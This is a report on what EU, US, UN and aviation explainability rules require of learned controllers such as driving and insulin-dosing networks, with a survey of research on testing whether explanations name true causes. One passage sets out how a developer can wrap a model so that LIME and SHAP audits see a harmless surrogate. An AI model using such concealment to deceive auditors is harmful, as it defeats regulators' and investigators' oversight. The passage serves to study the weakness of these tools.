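# What legal explainability mandates require of learned controllers

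## What a learned controller is and what explaining one can mean

A learned controller is a system that repeatedly turns observations into physical actions, using a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Driving models are the best-known kind; others dose insulin or steer aircraft away from collisions. Because no one wrote the rule, no one can simply look up why the controller acted as it did, and regulators have started to require, or at least recommend, that manufacturers provide some kind of explanation. The kind needed depends on who is asking. A file on how engineers built and tested a car may satisfy the authority that approves it, but a person hit by the car wants to know why it failed to stop.

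Four bodies of rules bear on these machines. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets common rules for AI systems across the EU's internal market. EU legislators amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what a manufacturer should submit before marketing a device that contains AI. The guidance is non-binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise it in fiscal 2027.

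In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations on fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The one on vehicle approval, UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presented that proposal and a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on AI to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026).

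### Policies and closed loops

In engineering, a controller is the part of a machine that sets its next action from the latest sensor readings. A thermostat is one example. The rule a controller follows is its policy, a function from observations to actions. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving in the standard notation. At time $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which the car cannot see directly. Its sensors produce an observation $o_t$, drawn from $P_{\mathrm{obs}}(o_t|s_t)$, and the policy $\pi$ outputs an action $a_t$. The action helps determine the next state $s_{t+1}$, and therefore the next observation. This makes the system a closed loop, and it runs without a person approving each action.

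A programmer writing control code by hand for a car approaching a stationary van might include a line such as "if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, brake fully". If the car hits the van, an engineer can compare that line with the logged speed and distance and find that the threshold was too low or the distance reading was wrong. A learned policy has no such line. It uses millions of numerical weights to turn camera images into a steering angle and a brake pressure, and none of those weights is labelled "van". If the same network controlled a warning light instead of the brakes, it would be an advisory model. The driver would see the light and decide what to do, and an investigator could later ask the driver about that decision.

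*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a learned policy that drives a car in a simulator. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the five latest sensor frames and produces an action, which no safety controller filters. The author reports hours of driving without a collision, though on roads with no other traffic, and as an observation rather than a measurement. In an hour the policy makes 72,000 decisions, each based on sensor frames that its earlier decisions helped to determine. Nobody could review decisions at that rate, so any explanation a law requires has to come before the drive, as a description, or after it, as an account of what happened.

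In open-loop tests, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines them, the model is tested on recorded drives and its actions do not affect later states, so errors cannot build on one another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly attributes the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results to this, because a policy that is driving encounters situations created by its own actions rather than those an expert driver got into. Explanations of single actions can also miss how errors build up. If a car scrapes a barrier, the controller's main error may have come several seconds earlier, when it let the car drift too wide into a bend for any later steering to prevent the collision. An explanation of the last action before impact could then be accurate but miss the error that caused it.

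### Four things that go by the name of explanation

Laws and standards use "transparency" and "explanation" for at least four products, written for different people.

| Product | Who reads it | What that reader needs | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the design | The authority that approves or inspects the product | Specifications, test evidence and the origin of the training data, in enough detail to judge conformity | What the product did on a given day |
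| Instructions for use | The operator | What the system does, where its limits lie, when to step in | How the system works inside |
| Record of events | The accident investigator | Time-stamped sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs, up to and through the event | Why those inputs led to those outputs |
| Account of a particular action | The injured person and their lawyer, and again the investigator | The reason for the action, in terms they can follow and contest | Whether the stated reason is the true one |

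The AI Act shows how easily the products are confused. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), written when the Act was still a proposal, reads the technical documentation in Article 11 as a form of explainability, meant to let the provider and later the authorities evaluate conformity. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) likewise separates "compliance-oriented" transparency from the "user-empowering" kind. Some lawyers read a duty to explain into Article 13 of the draft, which referred to letting users "interpret the system's output". *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), however, called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires all AI-based decisions to be explainable, and urged legislators to settle whether explainability was a separate duty or part of transparency.

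The Act as adopted contains a right to an explanation, in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article covers only certain high-risk systems listed in one annex. Its wording suits decisions such as refusing an application better than it suits control failures such as a car not braking.

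Robotics has a more orderly scheme, a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021, *IEEE P7001*). For investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, and level 3 adds a standard format and the robot's high-level decisions. The log does not have to contain the reasons for those decisions until level 4, which Winfield and colleagues note requires access to internal processes that a robot's software interface does not normally expose. Level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. Compliance requires much less, since a robot only has to reach level 1 for one of the five groups,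 and for users level 1 is a manual.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The table's last row requires a distinction from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of a controller's behaviour names what produced it, so someone can test the explanation by changing that factor and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the manufacturer of the car in the example says that it failed to brake because the van's white side blended into a bright sky. Then the car should brake when the scene is re-run with a dark van. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, even if it is plausible.

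An explanation can have either property without the other. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, and that researchers can measure it with user studies, which they cannot do for faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a common measure of plausibility, which scores an explanation by how closely the parts of the input it highlights match those a person would highlight. If a driving network recognises vans by their shadows, an explanation that highlights the shadows would score badly, while one that falsely highlights the vans themselves would score well. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on faithfulness.

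Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem. Testing an explanation by changing a factor is also a proxy, but it suits controllers because people who read about a crash mostly want to know what would have prevented it.

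The official vocabulary is looser. ISO/IEC (2025), the two international standards bodies acting jointly, set out definitions in the technical specification TS 6254:2025, partly to help organisations comply with regulatory requirements. Explainability there means that a given audience can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Transparency is a separate matter, the communication of appropriate information about the system to those with a stake in it. (P7001 draws the line elsewhere and makes explainability a subset of transparency.) A "cause" is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. The definitions then divide:

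- A "rationale" for one particular decision names at least one cause that actually played a part in how the system reached it.
- A "justification" is information sufficient for choosing that decision among the possible ones, with no assumption about which causes really affected the system.
- An "explanation" is the expression of either, in a way humans can understand.

Under this definition, a manufacturer that offers a justification has offered an explanation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a hypothetical independent monitor, which logs that a vehicle crossed the lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle and that this was an acceptable deviation in an emergency. The entry might well help the manufacturer in court. But a monitor outside the controller can establish only that the obstacle was there and that swerving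 was permissible, not that the controller swerved because of the obstacle. ISO/IEC note that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is defensible for someone who wants to know what to change in a loan application, but an accident investigator needs faithfulness more than ease of comprehension.

### What counts as the cause of a failure

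The definition of a cause that matters for failures is stricter than the one in TS 6254. A factor caused the failure if the failure would not have happened had the factor been different. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Applying it means changing the factor, in reality or in simulation, and checking whether the failure still happens. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a well-known weakness of the test on a neural network that steers a simulated car around obstacles.

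One way to explain a simulated crash is to remove some of the obstacles from the scene and run the simulation again. A variable $O$ equals 1 if the car fails in the same way as before and 0 otherwise. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that gives $O=1$ when they alone stand on the track. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene gives $O=0$. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it gives the same result.

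In their example the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 does not prevent it. Removing both does, so together they form a necessary explanation. A scene can have more than one, and here removing obstacle 6 also prevents the crash, though trivially. A but-for test on one factor at a time would identify neither obstacle 1 nor obstacle 3 as a cause. The definition therefore has to allow sets of factors, and Yaacov and colleagues give each member a "degree of responsibility", which is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 get one half each. The dark-van test above has the same weakness. If glare on the camera would have hidden a van of any colour, the car would drive on even if the van were dark, although the white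 paint was enough by itself to hide the van.

Since $O$ records only whether the car fails in the *same* way, a change that swaps one crash for another also counts as removing the cause. A more important limitation is that an intervention can find causes only among the factors someone thought to vary. The causal model here contains obstacles and treats the controller as a closed box, so it can only explain a crash as a list of obstacles, which are conditions in the scene. The problem a manufacturer has to fix usually lies elsewhere, in one of four places.

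The cause might be an association the model learned, such as one between pale, flat surfaces and open sky, or it might lie in the training data. *D'BEAST* (2026) tests the role of training data directly, using a driving agent that takes its actions from a learned table. It examines 47 decisions shortly before a failure where a worse policy chose badly and the fully trained agent would have chosen differently. Deleting a group of logged bad experiences from the agent's training changed its choice in all 47 cases, and in 46 it could be made to choose the bad action. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. Changing the choice did not always change the outcome. In nine valid trials, the trained agent took over from a failing policy at the critical decision and reached the goal in three; without the bad experiences, it failed in all nine. In the other six trials, the experiences explained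 the agent's choice but did not affect whether it failed. The method is also harder to apply to a large network than to a table, because deleting a few examples may mean training the network again.

A crash can also have causes outside the model and its data. Some are in the wider system, such as a dirty lens, a radar reading that other software discarded, or an emergency brake that engineers had switched off to avoid false alarms. Others are in the organisation, which may have cut the budget for filming pale vans or released an update without repeating its tests. All of these can be true of one crash, and each can pass the but-for test. An investigator who reports only the learned association has named a real cause, but whether it is the useful one depends on who is reading and what they can change.

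### Four questions for any rule

Four questions bring out what a given rule demands of an explanation:

1. Must anyone name a cause?
2. Must anyone check the explanation against the controller itself?
3. Must anyone keep the data that such a check needs?
4. Does anything follow if the explanation is wrong?

They separate a duty to document from a duty to find causes because a manufacturer can meet the first before the product has ever failed. The file describes what engineers designed and tested, and an assessor can check that it is complete. A duty to find causes begins with an event nobody planned for, and the answer can be false. Suppose the car's manufacturer reports that the van fell outside the conditions for which it had designed the system. That statement satisfies a rule that requires only a report of the event, even though it doesn't explain why the car kept going. If nobody has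 to test the statement, a plausible one passes as easily as a faithful one. If the car has overwritten its camera frames, nobody can test it. And if a wrong explanation carries no penalty, a manufacturer has little reason to spend money on finding the right one.

A rule can score well on one question and badly on the next, as Level 4 of P7001 does. It requires a log of the reasons for high-level decisions, and the levels below it secure much of the data needed to check those reasons. The standard also counts only honest information as compliant, so a false reason is a breach. But Winfield and colleagues describe the assessor's job as determining whether the required property is demonstrably present. A robot that logs a reason for every decision has that property, and the test would not reveal whether the reasons were wrong. The drafters also worried that an interpretation generated by the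 system could introduce errors.

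## Finding out which rules apply to a controller, and from when

Which rules apply to a controller, and from when, depends mostly on what the product is, where the manufacturer sells it, whether the learned part is a safety component, and whether the text in question is law, guidance or a draft. It helps to check these in that order, because the same network can fall under quite different rules in a pump, a car and an aircraft.

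### The product and its market

The sector a learned controller is used in determines its authority, its approval procedure and most of its binding rules, since no law is specific to learned controllers. A network that doses insulin is a medical device or part of one, and a network that steers is part of a vehicle. The AI Act also applies to such products, mainly through the sector laws.

Which sector laws apply depends on where the product is sold. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A pump sold in both Europe and the United States therefore needs both a European conformity assessment and an FDA review, and neither replaces the other. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same vehicle regulation recognise one another's approvals. The United States belongs instead to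 a parallel 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

### Whether the learned part is a safety component

Article 6(1) of the AI Act treats AI as high-risk under two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. An insulin-dosing controller meets both conditions. The EU's medical device regulation puts closed-loop therapeutic systems in class III, its highest risk class. Every class III device needs assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to check that products meet the law's requirements.

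The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify.

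The exclusion for "automation" will not cover most controllers that move, brake or dose something, because under the next paragraph of the Act, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. For example, a learned scheduler that sends lifts to the busiest floors is not a safety component if the worst it can do is keep people waiting. If it can also move a lift while the doors are open, it is one, even if the manufacturer describes its purpose as efficiency.

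### Two lists, and why the three products part ways

Annex I has two lists. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The manufacturer must prepare technical documentation, build in logging and supply instructions for use. The assessment under the sector's own law also covers these requirements.

Section B includes cars, trains and marine equipment. Article 2(2) exempts these products from nearly all of the Act. The classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a that lets member states allow real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112 still apply. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, also apply once sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The Act's fines and its duties to document, log and report serious incidents therefore do not apply directly to a carmaker.

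Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under those laws on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include documentation, logging and instructions for use. Articles 107 and 109 cover motor vehicles, and Article 108 covers civil aviation. The Omnibus made these amendments apply from 27 July 2026 and extended the aviation one to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation.

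The instruction binds the Commission rather than the manufacturer. It is weak because it sets no deadline and the Commission can take a requirement into account without copying it. Under a recital in the Omnibus, sector acts are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". For cars, the Commission adopted the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, two years before the AI Act, so the instruction will matter only when the Commission next revises or replaces those rules.

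Section B covers the civil aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. A learned collision-avoidance function in a drone is therefore on the list, while the same function in a crewed airliner is on neither list. This makes little practical difference, because the instruction in Article 108 extends to the airworthiness rules for both, so the manufacturer has to look to EASA for its duties in either case.

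### Products that have moved, or may move

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the Omnibus moved it to Section B to avoid overlap with the EU's machinery regulation. Until that regulation applies on 20 January 2027, a factory robot with a learned controller falls under the older machinery directive, 2006/42/EC. The Commission's mandate is much firmer for machinery than for cars. It must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 and the Act's articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The vehicle and aviation instructions mention none of those four articles.

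Medical devices may be next. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025 to simplify the device rules, would also move the two device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The German Medical Association (2026) quotes the provision, Article 4, in a position paper.

Parliament's March 2026 position on the Omnibus would have moved everything in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to stay in Section A, and the industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position won. Parliament then approved the compromise, which moved only machinery, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised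 rules on artificial intelligence*.

The Commission's separate proposal on devices is still pending. In June 2026 a progress report from the Council of the EU found that the text needed more work before member states could agree a common position, and ministers passed the file to the incoming Irish presidency (Agence Europe, *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*). Parliament's health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). After that vote, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on one text. The clause on Annex I will need at least some redrafting, because it would list the device regulation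 as point 21 of Section B, a number now used for machinery.

So in early December 2026 devices are still in Section A. People who know the field disagree about how much a move would change:

- Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that high-risk duties would then apply to devices only where a Commission act expressly made them apply.
- Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against the same move in the Omnibus, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label and lose the meaningful duties.
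- Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, holds that developers would face the same requirements under either list, because the EU would have transferred them into the device regulations.

Team-NB is right only once that transfer has happened. The German Medical Association made the same point when it asked that the transfer not take effect before the new device rules do. For machinery, the Omnibus has a deadline meant to prevent such a gap. A device manufacturer planning for 2028 should assume that Section A still applies, and little of the work will be wasted if Team-NB turns out to be right.

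### The dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, fixed two dates for them:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to

A dosing controller has to comply from the later date, a year after the original one. Learned controllers that work as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water fall under Annex III instead, as critical infrastructure, and have to comply eight months earlier.

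In August 2028, the duties start to apply directly to medical devices. For machinery, that date is the deadline for the Commission's new requirements, and aviation equipment has no comparable deadline. Summaries of the Omnibus can mislead on this point. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), for example, groups all three under August 2028.

There is also a grace period for each type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a pump before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is not obvious how this applies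 to retraining. New weights can change how a pump doses while every other part stays the same, so a manufacturer that relies on the grace period should be ready to defend each update to the control policy.

The duties that arrive in 2028 may also be lighter than those now in the Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify where Section A products can skip a requirement because their sector law already gives equal or better protection. These exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection, but they can cover the articles on documentation, logging and instructions for use, which matter most for explanation, as well as others. Guidelines on applying the Act together with sector law are due on 1 August 2027. If the Commission keeps to these dates, a device manufacturer will have a year's notice of the remaining duties,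 though late standards were one reason for postponing the duties.

Notified bodies that now assess devices under the device regulations must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB fears that they could have to go through designation from scratch, so manufacturers may want to ask their notified body early what it plans to do.

### Law, guidance or draft

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows whether an EU act is in force, but individual duties in the act can start to apply later. The AI Act has been in force for over two years, and a dosing controller still has no high-risk duties under it. The other texts need more care, because several that people discuss as rules are not binding.

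The FDA's January 2025 guidance is still a draft, which the agency hopes to finalise in the fiscal year ending September 2027. Even the final version won't be binding, so a company may depart from it if it can satisfy the reviewer in another way. Manufacturers are bound by the US device statute and the regulations under it, which cover review before marketing, quality systems and reports of injuries.

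**UN Regulation No. 185** is still a draft in treaty law, although the UNECE forum voted for it in June 2026 and news reports described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, with the number 185 still in square brackets. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and it will enter into force on the day of adoption. A single country can also stay out by objecting or by giving notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. A country that applies the regulation must recognise approvals from the others, but whether a vehicle needs an approval there depends on its own law.

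**Global Technical Regulation No. 26** is the companion text under the 1998 agreement, and the forum adopted it at the same June session. It has no objection period, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself. A country that voted for it must put it through its own rule-making process, but may decide at the end not to adopt it. The text becomes binding for cars sold in the United States only if the federal road safety regulator writes it into US vehicle standards.

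EASA's NPA 2025-07 is still a consultation on new rules. Its specifications are general, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt them to the separate fields of aviation. Meanwhile, an applicant has to satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and EASA can add special conditions if a design is too novel for those rules to cover.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting **ARP6983/ED-324**, a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. As an industry standard, it will have no legal force of its own. How much it matters will depend on whether EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration accept it as a way to show compliance.

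The table applies all this to three products. The 2028 column gives each product's legal position after 2 August of that year, assuming no legislature changes the law before then.

| Product | Binding in December 2026 | Binding after 2 August 2028 | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin-dosing controller sold in the EU and the US | EU medical device regulation; US device statute and regulations | The same, plus the AI Act's high-risk duties in the EU, unless the grace period covers the model | The move to Section B; which AI Act duties the delegated acts will cut; the final FDA guidance, which will not bind |
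| Driverless car sold in the EU | EU vehicle approval law, including Regulation 2022/1426 | The same; the AI Act's requirements only as far as the Commission has written them into vehicle rules | UN Regulation No. 185, until the objection period ends; when the Commission will act on the AI Act's instruction |
| Collision-avoidance network in an airliner certified in the EU | Civil aviation regulation and existing airworthiness rules, with any special conditions | The same, plus whatever AI rules the Commission and EASA have adopted by then | NPA 2025-07 and the second proposal; whether authorities will accept ARP6983/ED-324 |

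## Testing whether an explanation names the cause of a failure

Engineers have several tools for explaining a controller's failure, but nearly all of them return an answer whether or not it is right. Researchers first tested such tools for faithfulness on image classifiers and game-playing programs, and later on driving models and robots. Several popular tools did badly, which matters for compliance because their output looks like evidence.

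### How the main tools work

A learned controller might be a network that turns a camera image into a brake command between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Most tools for explaining such a command are post-hoc, which means they work on a network that has already been trained.

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the command. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes the common versions. The simplest computes the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel of the image $x$ would change the output $S$. Guided backpropagation does almost the same but discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. Other tools blur one patch of the image at a time and record how much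 the output changes.

LIME and SHAP give each input feature a number for its contribution to one particular output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on all of them and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), it looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} [f(x')-g(x')]^2\, w_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

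where $f$ is the network, $x'$ is an altered copy, $w_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use many features.

SHAP chooses its weights so that the contributions approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among players. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

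$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have typical ones. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction weights each change so that the sum is the average over every order in which features could be added. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 on a dry day, 0.8 on a rainy day, 0.3 at a dry dusk and 0.1 at a rainy dusk. Rain lowers the output by 0.1 if it is added before dusk is, and by 0.2 if dusk is added first, so its value is −0.15. Dusk gets −0.65, the average of −0.6 and −0.7, and the two values account for the total drop of 0.8.

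An engineer can check these numbers, because they predict how far the output will move when the features change. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this, *infidelity*, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the standard ones. It is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual movement:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

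Here $I$ is a change to the input, $s$ is the model's output and $\phi$ lists the contributions. A low infidelity score is good, but the score depends on which changes the engineer tries. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity as one of several criteria that can conflict.

A counterfactual example is an altered input, as close to the original as possible, on which the controller acts differently. For instance, a program might search for the smallest change to an image that switches the action from "keep rolling" to "brake". The explanation is always correct in the narrow sense that the altered image does change the action. But the smallest change may be a scatter of pixel values that no camera would record, and several quite different changes may be equally small. The example also covers only one action.

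Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a path for the car and a written explanation. For example, a model might output text saying that the car is slowing for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, then a path that slows down. In many designs, the network uses its own text as input when it generates the path, so the text could affect the driving. In others, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

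### What the early tests found

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed the same throughout.

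"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested guided backpropagation, a method meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, on networks trained with shuffled labels. A network can only memorise such labels, yet the method still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained network. In a crash report, a map like that could outline the pedestrian whether or not the braking network had responded to anyone.

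Passing the test is weak evidence, since it shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. The result can also vary with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ran the weight test on networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to driving, and reported one detector whose maps failed.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied agents that play Atari games and are simple closed-loop controllers. They collected 46 claims about such agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with any further or more direct evidence. They then tested three explanations in versions of the games whose state they could edit.

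In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps are bright around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. But it faded when the researchers moved the tunnel left and grew stronger when they moved it right, so the brightness depended at least as much on location as on the tunnel itself.

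In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse by differing amounts, but the maps barely changed, and the correlation between the change in play and the change in the maps was at most 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how it affected play. Moving enemies closer to the player or farther away also had almost no effect on how brightly the maps marked them. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

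A different problem arises when the controller scores well while relying on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person, with the dashboard in view. An indicator there lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on recorded drives, where the light and the braking always go together. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so nothing prompts the network to start braking.

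*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that giving a network more information can make it worse at control. The experiments displayed the previous action on the screen in three Atari games and added it to the inputs in two control tasks. Networks given the previous action matched the demonstrations almost perfectly, but needed far more demonstrations to perform well in control, or never did. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues also describe low error on recordings combined with poor closed-loop performance in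 *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying previous actions as a widespread form of this problem.

A manufacturer that reports only accuracy on recorded drives could therefore present the worse of two controllers as the better one. De Haan and colleagues found the right cues by experiment. They trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, let it act with different subsets, and favoured the subsets that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs.

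Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can largely decide what LIME and SHAP report. Both tools query the model with altered inputs, and these differ enough from real data that a second model can learn to recognise them. The developer wraps the original model $f$ like this:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

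where $\psi$ is a harmless model that only the explanation tool will meet. They built classifiers for crime and credit data that decided purely on race or gender, and gave $\psi$ a single innocent feature to decide on. LIME then ranked that innocent feature first in every held-out case in two data sets and in 91% of cases in the third. With SHAP, the wrapper pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases. Fooling SHAP had a price, because the wrapped models agreed with the originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

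These models classified tabular data and did not control anything, but the weakness can matter even when a carmaker is honest. If an explanation tool tests a braking network on images unlike any that a camera records, the results may not reflect how the network behaves on real roads.

### Whether driving models act on the reasons they give

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several driving models on about 50,000 samples, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, but leaving out text data on the car's motion and route made them much worse. A model that received only those text data, with no images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version. Because the experiment compares differently trained models, it cannot show whether any one model acts on the reasoning it writes.

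Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasoning that four existing models write affects the paths they choose. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model choose a path from the edited version with everything else unchanged. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with filler. Others kept it fluent but changed the decision, for instance from a nudge left to a nudge right. Any rewording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They then compared the remaining shift with the shift from blanking the cameras.

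In AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on whether text was present than on what it meant. Deleting or blanking out the text shifted the path by 15.65% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning shifted it by 3.26%. Changing the meaning had a larger effect in a third model, Alpamayo-1.5, at 14% to 19% of the camera effect.

They also checked, without editing anything, whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" ended up on that side. The table gives both results for the three models they ran on the same set of real driving events.

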